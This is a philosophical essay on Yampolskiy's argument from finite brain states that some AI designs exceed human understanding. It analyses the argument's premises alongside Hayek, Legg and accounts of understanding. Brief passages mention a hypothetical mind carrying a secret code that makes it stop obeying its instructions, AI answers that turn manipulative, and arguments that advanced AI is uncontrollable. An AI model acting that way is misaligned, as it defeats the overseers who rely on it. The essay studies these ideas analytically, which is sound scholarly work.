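# Can humans fully understand every AI design? The argument from finite brain states

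## The claim that some minds have too many states to be understood

In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), a paper on the variety of possible minds, Roman Yampolskiy argues that humans can never fully understand every possible AI. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety and in particular its limits. His argument from finite brain states takes up three sentences and relies on counting alone. He reasons roughly that a mind is a program and a program is a number. Since there are infinitely many such numbers, he argues, some minds can be in far more distinct states than a human mind can. A human mind has only finitely many states, so he concludes that "there are minds which can never be fully understood by a human mind". For the last step he uses the pigeonhole principle, the rule that if there are more things than boxes to put them in, some box must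 hold more than one thing.

### States, bits and designs

A state is one complete configuration of a system at a moment. A light switch has two states, on and off. Two switches have four, because each position of one can occur with each position of the other, and three switches have eight. A bit is a unit of memory that can hold either a 0 or a 1, so a memory of n bits has 2^n possible states. Eight bits have 2^8 = 256, from 00000000 to 11111111, and each additional bit doubles the count. A memory of a thousand bits, about enough to store one sentence of plain text, has a 302-digit number of possible states.

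A design is the program or specification that fixes how a system behaves. Engineers can write a design as a finite string of bits, and the length of that string is its description length. Description length can differ greatly from the number of states, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, an 8-bit memory that adds one at every clock tick and returns to zero after 255 passes through 256 states, but its rule fits on one line. Widening the memory to a thousand bits changes only the number at which the rule starts over, but the count of states grows from three digits to 302.

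According to the pigeonhole principle, if there are more items than boxes, at least two items must share a box. Among thirteen people, for example, at least two were born in the same month. Similarly, if someone gives each of the 256 states of an 8-bit memory one of 100 names, at least two states will have the same name, however the names are assigned. Anyone who knows only that name cannot tell which of those states the memory is in.

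Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose weights are learned numbers that determine what they compute. Training sets the weights through repeated small adjustments, so no programmer chooses them or knows beforehand what any one of them is for. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a network computes and how. They look inside it for parts and steps that a person can follow, then check whether these account for its behaviour.

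### From infinitely many minds to minds beyond understanding

Yampolskiy uses "mind" broadly, for any working intelligence that has knowledge of its environment, including an artificially intelligent robot or program. He begins from materialism, the view that minds are entirely physical. If this is right, he argues, then accurate software simulations of human and animal minds are possible, and these belong to the same class as the programs that engineers write. He concludes that the space of all minds is the space of programs that show intelligence when they run in a suitable body or environment. He grants that a string of digits is not a mind on its own, so he assumes a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

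Every program is a string of binary digits, which can also be read as a whole number. Each mind therefore has its own number, although not every number encodes a mind. To show that there are infinitely many minds, Yampolskiy starts with a mind whose favourite number is N, copies it, and changes the copy's favourite number to N + 1. Repeating this step gives an endless series of minds, provided that a difference in one known fact is enough to make two minds distinct. He also gives a version that varies the design instead of the knowledge, in which one mind pauses for a nanosecond after every computational step, the next pauses for two nanoseconds, and so on.

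Yampolskiy writes that each design corresponds to an integer and so is finite, but that because the number of minds is infinite, some have many more states than others. The example of the favourite numbers helps show why one might think so. Writing down a number N takes about log2 N bits, or twenty bits for a number around a million. A mind far enough along the series therefore needs more memory than M, and so has more possible states, even though it differs from M only in the number it prefers. Yampolskiy adds that the property "holds for all minds", which presumably means that for any mind, human or artificial, there are others with far more states. On that reading, the limit is not specific to the human brain, and a very large AI system would also face minds that it could not fully understand. Yampolskiy mentions only in a subordinate clause that a human mind has finitely many states,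 and gives no figure or reference.

He names the pigeonhole principle but does not say what the items and the boxes are. The boxes are presumably human mental states. The items might be the states of one large mind or the designs on the endless list, which would make two different arguments. He also does not define full understanding here. Later, when discussing communication, he says that one mind understands another's function if it can predict the other's output with high accuracy. That definition is weaker than the word "fully" suggests, and he does not connect the two passages.

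It is also a little surprising that his argument about understanding counts states instead of using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. He proposes rating designs by that measure shortly before the passage. A number such as 10^13 has a short representation, while 10,000 random digits have none.

### Later uses of the passage

A conference version of the paper appeared in 2015 as *The Space of Possible Mind Designs*. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes the passage from this version word for word in a review of earlier work, alongside other results that Yampolskiy takes to support the incomprehensibility of AI. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes it again in a long list of evidence that people cannot fully control advanced AI, though going from not understanding a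 system to not controlling it requires a separate argument. Within six years, Yampolskiy had made a remark about the range of possible minds part of a case about control, without changing its wording or adding an estimate of the number of human mental states.

Yampolskiy (2022) also uses the space of possible minds to make a different point in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the journal version of the controllability paper. He argues that safe designs would make up only a tiny minority of an infinite number, so nobody should expect to find one by chance. In *Taxonomies of Intelligence*, published in the journal *Seeds of Science*, Yampolskiy (2023) returns to the original subject. He again starts from the premise that all minds are software and describes the space they form as infinite.

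### Unexplainability and incomprehensibility

The 2019 paper also makes two new claims about explanations of an AI system's decisions. The first, which Yampolskiy calls unexplainability, is that for certain decisions no one can provide an explanation that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". The second, incomprehensibility, is that for certain decisions no human can completely understand a 100% accurate explanation.

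Neither definition mentions states, and a system with an enormous number of them might still make a decision that a person could follow completely. Yampolskiy gives the example of a superintelligent chess program that justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. Both definitions also cover only "certain decisions", so a few hard cases would satisfy them, whereas the 2014 claim is about understanding a mind as a whole.

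The grounds are different too. For unexplainability, Yampolskiy imagines a neural network that decides on mortgage applications by weighing a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that lists every feature and weight is accurate, but it only copies the model and doesn't help anyone understand it. Naming just the one or two most important features is easy to follow, but it leaves out the others, which also contributed and may have changed the decision. He then treats this as a compression problem. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the complete model while keeping everything relevant to the decision, and the pigeonhole principle rules out any method that shortens every string without loss. There are eight three-bit strings but only four two-bit strings, so if all eight were shortened to two bits, some would share a shortened version, and nobody could recover the original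 from it.

This use of the pigeonhole principle is clearer than the one in 2014, because the items are plainly strings of length N and the boxes are strings of length N − 1. It shows that some strings cannot be compressed without loss, but not that the string behind a given decision is one of them. The theorem also concerns only lossless compression, whereas on his own account an explanation need only keep what is relevant to the decision.

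Yampolskiy first argues for incomprehensibility from differences in ability. People need a certain level of intelligence to grasp a given idea, he says, and since nobody has ever tested above an IQ of 250, a concept that demanded more would be out of reach for everyone. He also treats an ideal explanation as a proof that the decision was correct, so that known limits on mathematical proof also apply to explanations. Some proofs are too long for anyone to survey, and by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Yampolskiy concedes that translating decisions into mathematical conjectures need not preserve their meaning. This concession is important because an unprovable statement about whole numbers makes a decision unexplainable only if explaining the decision requires proving that statement.

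### Which of the claims has a proof

Yampolskiy reassessed his two 2019 claims with Mario Brcic of the University of Zagreb in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021). Brcic and Yampolskiy list more than forty results that bear on AI and note whether each has a proof and whether that proof is rigorous. They mark both 2019 claims as not proven because each treats an explanation as a proof and then borrows theorems about proofs. They add that the 2019 paper defines understanding only vaguely, as the checking of a proof, and does not say how to measure accuracy. These objections do not refute the claims, which may hold on other grounds.

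Brcic and Yampolskiy also list under incomprehensibility a separate theorem, published by the computer scientist Charlesworth in 2006, and mark it as proven. The theorem defines comprehending a system as producing correct proofs about it. They mark uncontrollability, the thesis Yampolskiy had supported with the pigeonhole passage in 2020, as proven only with qualifications, because the proof is not rigorous and covers only degenerate conditions, such as an order to disobey.

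The pigeonhole passage has no entry in the survey's table, and the survey does not cite the paper it comes from, so the passage has neither grade. A reader might have expected to find it there, because Brcic and Yampolskiy trace most of their results to capacity disparity, a difference in size between two domains that people try to move between. A human mind facing a mind with far more states seems to be a clear example. Brcic and Yampolskiy write that humans, as agents of finite capabilities, have strict limits on what they can comprehend, but add that researchers do not seem to have studied or measured those limits well.

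The 2014 claim matters for interpretability because, if it holds, some systems could never be completely explained, however good the methods become. In his 2019 paper, Yampolskiy warns that without an accurate explanation of a failure it is hard to prevent the next one, and that people who grow used to accepting an AI system's answers without reasons could not tell when those answers became wrong or manipulative. Such systems may never be built, since the claim is only that they exist somewhere in the space of possible minds. But a developer who did build one would have to decide whether to run it knowing that no one would ever fully explain it.

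## What the pigeonhole principle proves about minds and designs

Yampolskiy does not list his premises, and his three sentences could be read as either of two arguments, one based on the number of states of a single very large mind (the states version) and the other on the number of designs of all possible minds (the designs version). The states version depends on a false premise. The designs version is valid, though it proves less than Yampolskiy's wording suggests. No rebuttal of the passage seems to have appeared in print.

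### A mental state for every state of the system

Written out in full, the states version looks like this:

1. A human mind has a finite number of possible states.
2. Some possible minds have more states than that.
3. To understand a mind fully, a person needs a separate mental state for each of its states.
4. By the pigeonhole principle, at least two states of such a mind would have to share one human mental state.
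5. Therefore no human can fully understand such a mind.

The first premise is plausible if minds are physical, and the series of minds with ever larger favourite numbers includes minds with as many states as the argument requires. The conclusion also follows from the premises. The problem is the premise that full understanding requires a separate mental state for each state of the system. Yampolskiy does not state this premise, but without it the number of states in the larger mind has no bearing on whether a person can understand that mind.

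A 64-bit version of the earlier 8-bit counter shows that the premise is false. It has 2^64 states, or about 1.8 × 10^19, and a person who looked at one state per second would need about 585 billion years to see them all. Yet one sentence explains it: its number goes up by one at every tick and returns to zero after the highest value. Anyone who understands that sentence can work out, without thinking about the states one by one, which state follows any given state, how many ticks the counter takes to return to the same state, and whether it ever skips a number.

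A human brain probably has far more than 1.8 × 10^19 states, so it could in principle set one aside for each state of the counter. But engineers can make the counter wider. If a person's memory holds B bits and the counter has B + 1, the counter has twice as many states as the person, and the same sentence explains it with one number changed. The person can also work out the next state. They start at the right-hand end, turn each 1 into a 0 until they reach the first 0, turn that into a 1, and leave the rest alone, so 01011 becomes 01100. As long as the digits stay in view, they only have to remember where they are and whether they are still carrying.

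The premise is right about a different task, keeping track of a system without looking at it. To know at every moment which number the counter has reached, a person does need a different mental state for each number. Yampolskiy's comparison in his 2019 paper is about tasks of this sort. He points out that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory, cannot recognise some languages that machines with more memory can.

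The textbook example is checking whether every opening bracket in a string has a matching closing one. Suppose an automaton with a hundred states reads a row of opening brackets. The row can contain any number of brackets from 0 to 100, which makes 101 possibilities, so at least two of them must leave the automaton in the same state. From then on it will treat those two rows alike, even though one needs more closing brackets than the other, so it will get at least one of them wrong. The pigeonhole principle proves a real limit here because each number of open brackets requires a different response.

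Yampolskiy concludes that people will similarly fail in practice to understand some explanations that superintelligent systems produce, although he grants that with infinite time they would in theory belong to the same class of machine. However, a person who loses count at the fortieth bracket still knows exactly what it means for brackets to balance, even though they can't check a long string in their head.

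The counter is easy to understand because its rule is short. An engineer could also build a 64-bit device by choosing the next state at random for each state. That device would have as many states as the counter, but a complete account would have to list about 1.8 × 10^19 random entries, which nobody could learn. The two devices differ in description length, which suggests that an argument about the limits of understanding should be based on the number of designs rather than the number of states.

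### A mental state for every design

The designs version has a more reasonable premise about understanding:

1. A human mind can hold B bits, so it has 2^B possible states.
2. There are more than 2^B relevantly different designs.
3. A person fully understands a design only when they are in a mental state that distinguishes it from every relevantly different design.
4. So no mental state can amount to full understanding of two relevantly different designs.
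5. By the pigeonhole principle, there are designs that this person cannot fully understand.

To see why someone might accept the premise about distinguishing designs, suppose a person would be in exactly the same state of mind whether an AI system had design X or design Y. If X and Y differ in a way that matters, the person has missed the difference, and it would be odd to say they fully understood either. The counter is no objection to this, because it is a single design and takes up only one box, however many states it runs through.

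There is one program of zero bits, two of one bit, four of two bits, and so on, which makes 2^(B+1) − 1 programs of at most B bits. A mind with B bits of capacity has only 2^B states. If B = 2, the mind has four states, but there are seven programs: the empty one, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. At most four programs can have their own state, which leaves three without one. Letting two programs share a state does not help, because the person could not then tell them apart and would fully understand neither. For larger B, the share of programs without their own state is always just under half.

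This is a generous estimate of what a person could understand, because it assumes that every mental state is available for understanding some design. People also use their minds for other things. A person can understand a clock while hungry or while trying to remember a telephone number, so many different mental states would amount to the same understanding.

It is unclear whose mind B refers to. Two people might use the same pattern of bits to represent different designs, so one could understand a design that the other missed. But this changes the numbers very little. Yampolskiy puts the number of people who have ever lived at about 100 billion. Even if each of them understood a completely different set of designs, together they would cover at most 100 billion times 2^B, which is less than 2^(B+37). Allowing programs of up to B+37 bits therefore guarantees that there are some no human so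 far could have fully understood.

### Which designs go without

The proof does not identify which designs a person must miss. With B = 2, a mind could use its four states for the four longest programs and miss the other three, or for the three shortest and one of the rest. For any given program, some assignment of the states includes it. So the count alone cannot show that a particular AI system is beyond human understanding.

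Some other impossibility proofs do identify a case that fails. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), the computer scientist Shane Legg considers programs that read a sequence of bits and guess the next one. For any such program, he constructs a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its guess, so the program is wrong every time. If the program always guesses 0, the sequence is 1111…. Generating the sequence takes only the program and a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the program.

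In the passage on communication, Yampolskiy defines understanding a mind's function as predicting its output accurately. Legg's construction also bears on this definition. If a machine contained an exact copy of the way a certain person makes predictions, and always did the opposite of what the copy predicted, that person could never predict it and so, by this definition, would not understand it. But they could know exactly how it worked, which suggests that prediction is at least not the only thing people mean by understanding.

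The designs version also applies only to long designs. There are 2^B − 1 programs shorter than B bits, so each could have its own mental state, and counting sets no limit on understanding them. In the small example, these are the empty program, 0 and 1, which fit into four states. The share a person could fully understand falls quickly as longer programs are included, and among all programs up to B + 10 bits long it is at most about one in 2,000. Counting does not establish how large B is for a human brain. If a person can spare only part of their memory for a design, the relevant B is the size of that part.

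Legg finds a similar threshold for prediction, even though he allows his predictors unlimited time and storage. He shows that a program that can learn to predict every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to n bits must be at least about n bits long, and that some program only slightly longer than n bits can do it. A program learns to predict a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

But a very short predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever, a program that always guesses 0 will be right about every bit after the first million. The predictor needs to be long only if it has to learn every sequence up to a given complexity. Similarly, the argument about designs shows that a person cannot fully understand every design of a certain length, but they could still fully understand many much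 longer designs.

### One rule for infinitely many minds

A person can also understand many designs at once by learning what they have in common. Yampolskiy's own proofs that there are infinitely many minds are good examples. Someone who understands the original mind M, and knows that the copies differ from it only in their favourite numbers, understands everything else about every mind in the series. Similarly, someone who understands one of the minds with longer and longer pauses, and knows how the length of the pause changes, understands them all.

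However, a rule that covers many minds is not always enough to understand them. Yampolskiy describes a simple procedure that would eventually list every possible mind. It goes through the whole numbers in order, checks whether each one encodes a mind, and keeps those that do. No general method can check every program this way, so he suggests putting an arbitrary time limit on the check. A person could understand this procedure perfectly and still know nothing about how any mind on the list thinks. The rule for the favourite numbers is more useful because a person who understands M can use it to work out what each copy will do.

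The designs version still applies to the favourite-number minds, because a person whose memory holds B bits cannot have a separate state for every number of B + 1 bits. But the person fails to grasp only which number a mind prefers. Most people would probably not care about this gap in their understanding of an AI system, and the counting argument does not show that the gaps are ever more serious than this.

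The argument doesn't show that they are harmless either. Suppose that instead of a favourite number, N is a secret code that makes the mind stop following its instructions. The series still contains just as many minds. A person could know that every mind in the series has such a code and still not know the code of the one in front of them. The missing number would then matter a great deal, even though the person understood the rest of the design.

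Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, a paper on which activities different minds could enjoy, draw a stronger conclusion from a similar count. They treat the space of possible minds as the set of possible cognitive algorithms, of which human minds can perform only a limited number, and conclude that most possible minds are more intelligent than human ones. But this implies only that infinitely many minds lie outside the human range. The favourite-number minds are no more intelligent than M, and the minds with longer and longer pauses are slower, so infinitely many minds could differ from human ones without being any cleverer. The meaning of "most" is also unclear for an infinite list, since the answer can depend on how the list is ordered.

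### Understanding over time and designs that do the same thing

One possible objection to the designs version is that people do not understand complicated things in a single instant. A mathematician following a long proof thinks about one step at a time and may never have the whole proof in mind at once. Perhaps full understanding of a design is therefore a sequence of mental states, and there are many more sequences than states.

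This is true, but a finite life still contains only finitely many sequences of states. If a person can be in any of 2^B states at each of T moments, they can go through at most 2^(BT) different sequences. With B = 2 and T = 3, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sequences, but 127 programs of at most six bits. So the argument works as before, with BT in place of B. The threshold is much higher, and would be enormous for a long life.

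The actual number of sequences is probably smaller, because a person's state at each moment depends on their previous state and on what they perceive. If the mind were deterministic and perceived nothing, its first state would determine all later ones, so there would be no more sequences than states.

It also matters whether the person has to retain the understanding. Suppose two people with identical minds read thousand-page specifications that differ in one line on page 12. Their states differ on page 12, but by the last page both may have forgotten the line and be in the same state. They would then have to look the line up to give different answers about it. For understanding that a person retains after reading, the limit is again 2^B, however long they spent reading.

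Another possible reply is that the argument counts too many designs. Programmers can write the same calculation in many ways, and a person who understands what one version does might reasonably claim to understand the others. If programs that always give the same outputs for the same inputs count as one design, the seven programs in the small example might be only three or four designs, and four states would be enough for all of them. Under this way of counting, the figure of 2^(B+1) − 1 no longer proves that some design of B bits or fewer lacks a brain state of its own. The figure also includes programs that aren't minds, which is another reason not to rely on it.

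Yampolskiy's favourite-number series avoids both difficulties. Everything in it is a mind if M is, and no two are equivalent, since they give different answers when asked for their favourite number. There are 2^(B+1) whole numbers that fit into B + 1 bits, twice the number of human mental states, so there are too few states for each mind to have its own. Each mind's description is somewhat longer than B bits because it includes the description of M as well as the number, but the argument remains valid.

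It is less clear which of the pausing minds to count as equivalent. They may all reach the same answers, and Yampolskiy says that their underlying problem-solving abilities may be comparable, but that the faster minds would dominate the slower ones in the same environment. Someone who only wanted to know their conclusions could treat them all as one design, but the differences in speed would matter to someone who had to compete with them. The premise doesn't specify which differences count as "relevantly" different, so the number of designs to understand depends partly on what a person wants to know.

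### Hayek's argument about classification

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a longer argument for a similar limit in *The Sensory Order* (1952), more than sixty years before Yampolskiy's paper. Hayek regards the brain as an apparatus that classifies nerve impulses, and explanation as a complicated form of classification in which the brain models how several things will behave together. He claims that any classifying apparatus must be more complex than the objects it classifies. He infers that "no explaining agent can ever explain objects of its own kind", and therefore that the human brain can never fully explain its own operations. He adds that a more complex brain might explain ours but could not fully explain itself. Yampolskiy seems to mean much the same when he says that his result "holds for all minds".

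Lewis (2017), in *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*, calls this a computational argument and traces it to an essay Hayek published in 1943. According to Lewis, Hayek was trying to answer behaviourists and others who wanted scientists to describe human action in purely physical terms, without mentioning beliefs or purposes. If nobody can fully explain a mind physically, social scientists must keep using mental terms.

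To make the claim about complexity precise, Hayek measures an object's complexity by the number of headings under which the apparatus classifies it. He measures the apparatus's complexity by the number of classes to which it can respond differently. Suppose a machine sorts objects by whether they are round, whether they are red and whether they are heavy. Each object has a complexity of three, but there are eight combinations, so a machine that responds differently to each combination has a complexity of eight. With n yes-or-no headings there are 2^n combinations. Hayek gives the number as 2^(n+1), which looks like a slip, but either figure is larger than n.

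This shows that the machine has more possible responses than a single object has properties, but not yet that one machine cannot explain another of the same complexity. To show that, Hayek needs to treat the second machine as an object, and he argues that telling apart all the possible schemes of classification would take an apparatus of a much higher order of complexity.

Suppose the sorting machine drops each of the eight kinds of object into a separate bin. There are 40,320 ways to match eight kinds to eight bins, so there are 40,320 possible machines of this type, each with a complexity of eight. A machine with only eight responses cannot respond differently to each of these 40,320 machines.

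This is the premise of the designs version, since Hayek in effect requires an explanation of a machine to distinguish it from every other machine it might have been. The conclusion no longer follows if the range of possible machines is smaller. For example, eight of the 40,320 machines use the bins in the same fixed order and differ only in which bin comes first. A machine with eight responses could tell those eight apart, even though each is as complex as the machine classifying them. So a classifier can distinguish objects as complex as itself, as long as they do not vary too much.

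When Hayek turns from sorting objects to building models, he seems to rely on a premise closer to that of the states version. He argues that a mind with a model of several elements must be more complex than any one arrangement of them, because it must also be able to represent how each element would behave in many other situations. This would follow if each situation needed its own part of the model. But the rule for the 64-bit counter covers all 1.8 × 10^19 situations, so a person who knows it does not need to represent any of them separately.

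Hayek's example of a calculating machine has a similar weakness. He says that if the highest number the machine can show is 999,999,999, it can perform far more calculations than it can count. There are 500,000,000 ways of adding two different numbers to get 999,999,999, another 499,999,999 ways of getting 999,999,998, and so on. These sums alone come to 2.5 × 10^17, an 18-digit number that the machine cannot display. But a person who notices the pattern can work out the total in one line, as the square of 500,000,000. The example shows a limit on the length of the numbers the machine can display, and somebody with an equally small display could still know how the machine adds.

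Few people have examined Hayek's reasoning in detail. Gorazda (2013), in *Granice wyjaśnienia naukowego Część II* ("Limits of scientific explanation, Part II"), says that Hayek hardly appears in the literature on the philosophy of mind, and that those who have discovered his theory tend to defend it. Gorazda broadly accepts the argument but stresses that it rests on very strong assumptions, particularly a computational theory in which the mind is an apparatus for classifying stimuli. Yampolskiy makes a similar assumption when he treats all minds as software.

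Hayek is more careful than Yampolskiy about what the limit applies to. He distinguishes explaining the principle, which covers what many cases have in common, from explaining the details of a particular case. Most people who know how clocks work could not predict how fast a particular clock would run before it was built. Similarly, a physicist with a complete theory of how waves form may still be unable to predict the shape of one wave at a certain place on the ocean. Hayek regards predicting the wave as a practical difficulty and the brain's explanation of itself as an absolute limit, but he thinks people can know the principle in both cases. He also says that the two kinds of explanation differ in degree and that, strictly speaking, no explanation gets beyond the principle, so on his view nobody fully understands even a clock if full understanding means having every detail.

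He also allows that people who know only the principle on which the brain works might be able to build a machine that reproduces its action and predicts what it will do. He compares this to building a calculating machine to solve a problem that nobody has solved. The builders know the rules the answer will obey, but they have to run the machine to find the answer.

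## What it means to understand a system fully

Whether humans can fully understand a very large mind depends on what full understanding is, which Yampolskiy leaves open. The same question arises even for a clock. Hayek held that no explanation covers its every detail, but most people would say that a clockmaker understands clocks. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of understanding, mostly for scientific theories and everyday events. These accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same system, so it helps to apply each one to a disk, a chess database and a simple mathematical game, where what there is to know is clearer than in an AI system.

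### A disk, a tablebase and the Game of Life

Suppose someone fills a one-terabyte disk with the results of coin tosses. The disk holds 8 × 10^12 bits, and a person reading one bit per second would need about 250,000 years to read them all. Engineers know very well how disks work. A request for the bit at a certain address returns the 0 or 1 stored there. But because the contents are random, reading one bit doesn't help predict the next.

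An endgame tablebase is a file that gives the result of perfect play by both sides from every chess position with only a few pieces left. Tablebases exist for all positions with up to seven pieces, of which there are hundreds of trillions. To build one, a computer starts from the positions that are already checkmate and works backwards. A position is won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. Positions that never get either label are draws. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves, and even grandmasters often cannot see the point of most of those moves.

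The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It runs on an unlimited grid of cells, each live or dead, with eight neighbours. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive at the next step, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and every other cell is dead. A child can learn this rule in a few minutes, but the R-pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, takes 1,103 steps to settle down, and no general method can determine whether one pattern will ever turn into another.

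### Predicting what a system does

Yampolskiy's definition of understanding requires predicting outputs with high accuracy. By that definition, nobody understands the contents of the disk, because anyone who guesses the bits will be right only about half the time. A good chess player understands the easy endings in the tablebase, such as king and queen against king, but not the hardest seven-piece positions. A person can work out a few steps of a small pattern in the Game of Life but will soon lose track.

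Yampolskiy also defines two minds as understanding each other if they produce similar outputs from the same inputs, for example by continuing a sequence of numbers in the same way. By this definition, two copies of a chess program would understand each other completely, even if neither contained any information about the other. He adds that two minds able to predict each other perfectly would be identical and would have no free will, which he links to how unpredictable a mind's behaviour is.

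Yampolskiy's claim about identity does not seem to follow. It would follow only if predicting a mind meant responding as that mind does. Two chess players might know each other's style well enough to predict every move the other made, and still choose different moves in the same position. If Yampolskiy were right, two different minds could never understand each other perfectly, whatever their size, and he would not need to count their states.

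### Knowing every relevant element

San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* quotes two definitions from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they do not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the ones they would need to check and justify the result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of these elements. One could take full understanding to be the absence of opacity, though Humphreys is not defining full understanding.

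Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose steps are too fast and too numerous for any human to examine. Large language models are a more recent example, because neither their users nor the engineers who build them can survey the steps behind an output in real time, according to Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026).

San Pedro stresses that only a process can be opaque, and that an algorithm or an equation is not opaque in itself. So a person can know the rule of the Game of Life completely, but a run of the game may still be opaque to them. The 1,103 steps of the R-pentomino are opaque to someone who has not followed them, but they are not essentially opaque, because a patient person could check them all, whereas nobody would live long enough to check a run of a trillion steps. A programmer can follow the few steps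 that look up one position in the tablebase, but not the computation that produced the whole file. Every bit on the disk is relevant to someone who wants to know its contents, and there are too many bits to learn.

San Pedro also argues that opacity comes in degrees. The same process may be less opaque to one person than to another, and learning more can often reduce its opacity. But when a process is essentially opaque, a person's own capacities limit how far its opacity can be reduced. This is close to Yampolskiy's idea, though Humphreys and San Pedro base the limit on the number and speed of the steps and do not count mental states.

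### Grasping a correct explanation

Many philosophers define understanding through explanation. In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) says that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it. Khalifa's *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* also focuses mainly on understanding why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Khalifa thinks this amounts to knowing a correct explanation and takes no special mental ability.

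Others think that knowing an explanation is not always enough. The philosopher Bradford Skow describes a person who knows that litmus paper turned red because someone dipped it in acid, but has no idea how acid changes the colour. Skow says this person does not yet understand why the paper turned red. Stephen Grimm, another philosopher, objects that such a strict requirement would rule out most everyday understanding. People chopping onions seem to understand why their eyes are watering, even if they know nothing about the chemistry. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, agrees that having the explanation is not enough, and proposes that grasping a property is roughly being able to recognise instances of it.

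One simple explanation covers every 1 on the disk. The coin landed heads and the drive recorded it. Someone who knows the backward method also understands why the tablebase labels a certain position a win. But the complete explanation of why White can always win from there may be a tree of moves and replies hundreds of moves deep, which nobody could grasp. Similarly, the rule of the Game of Life explains each step of the R-pentomino, but the shortest explanation of why it takes 1,103 steps to stabilize may be nearly as long as the run itself.

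Strevens and Khalifa analyse what it means to understand why one thing happens. Anyone applying their accounts to a whole system must also decide which of its many behaviours need explaining.

### Rebuilding the details from a short account

Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* describes a fellow student who memorised an entire proof for a logic exam. If the student had forgotten even a fairly trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers the main points and some general methods, and rebuilds the rest from these. Wilkenfeld thinks understanding consists in this ability. On this view, one person understands something better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation, and what counts as useful depends on the context.

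The disk fails this test because random bits have no pattern that could be used to rebuild them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that purely random observations are incomprehensible. They add that compression alone is not enough for understanding, since a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original. The Game of Life does much better because a person can use its rule to work out what any small pattern will do next.

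The tablebase is a less clear case. The rules of chess and the backward method fit on a few pages and determine every entry, so a computer can rebuild the whole file from them. But Wilkenfeld counts only what people can do with the information in their own heads. People who only know which button starts a prediction program do not understand much. He allows that a scientist whose computer has just frozen still understands the phenomenon, because they know what kind of result to expect and how to use the computer to get an exact one. By this measure, the programmer who built the tablebase understands quite a lot about it, while someone who can only look up positions understands very little, even though they can give the correct result for every position.

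Wilkenfeld also argues that understanding must simplify. When people correctly say that someone understands a very complicated system, they must be describing a mental state that fits in that person's mind, and any state that fits there is simpler than the system itself. Yampolskiy could accept this and reply that such a person understands the system, but not fully.

### Answering what-if questions

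Car mechanics who understand engines can usually anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others, even in an engine they have never seen. Grimm and several other philosophers consider this kind of ability central to understanding. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* proposes a rough measure of understanding, which is the range of circumstances, including ones that never occur, in which a person can predict what will happen. It adds that scientific understanding requires being able to explain the prediction to others. But the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how pedals move a bicycle or how a helicopter gets off the ground when they don't.

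The disk is easy by this standard. Flipping one bit reverses the value returned at that address and changes nothing else, so a person can predict the effect of any such change without knowing the disk's contents. The tablebase is much harder, because moving a king one square can turn a win into a draw for reasons no player can see. In the Game of Life, one extra live cell can affect only its neighbours at the next step, and only cells within a hundred cells of it after a hundred steps, but it may change the outcome completely within that area.

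| Standard | Disk of random bits | Chess tablebase | Game of Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the outputs | No, about half the guesses are wrong | Only for easier positions | Only for small patterns and short runs |
| Knowing every relevant element | No, there are too many bits | Yes for one look-up, no for building the file | Yes for the rule, no for a very long run |
| Grasping a correct explanation | Yes, the same one covers every bit | Yes for why the file has an entry, often no for why the position is won | Yes for each step, perhaps not for the final outcome |
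| Rebuilding details from a short account | No, there is no pattern | In part, since the method is short but takes too long to carry out | Yes for short runs |
| Answering what-if questions | Yes for changes to the bits | Often no | Yes for the next step, often no for the final outcome |

### Every detail, every input or every relevant fact

Much of the disagreement in the table comes from different ideas of what the person has to know. Full understanding could mean knowing every detail of a system, including its present configuration. It could also mean knowing what the system would do with every input, such as every chess position or every starting pattern. A more modest requirement is to know every fact relevant to some purpose.

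Knowing every detail of a design does not always mean knowing what it will do with every input. The Game of Life has only one rule, but people who know it perfectly still cannot say what every pattern will become. Someone could also know every move a chess program would make without knowing how it works, because two programs might choose the same move in every position while using different code.

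A person may need to know only a small part of all this for a given purpose. A technician who copies the disk has to know that it is full and that the copy matches, but not what any of the bits are. Similarly, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that people who want guarantees about a neural network's behaviour may need a very precise explanation, while others who only want to monitor or steer it may manage with a rougher one. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a neural network "at a given scale of precision", and add that people also have to choose how to measure precision. An explanation at the highest precision would include a lot of noise as well as the useful information.

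### Partial understanding and useful falsehoods

Understanding comes in degrees. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter understands why he is late home when he tells her that a meeting ran long. His wife, who has sat through such meetings, understands it better because she can work out what probably delayed it and how he felt. In *Muddy understanding*, Wilkenfeld (2017) treats accuracy and ability as two separate ways understanding can be better or worse. One person's account may be more accurate than another's, while the other person can do more with theirs.

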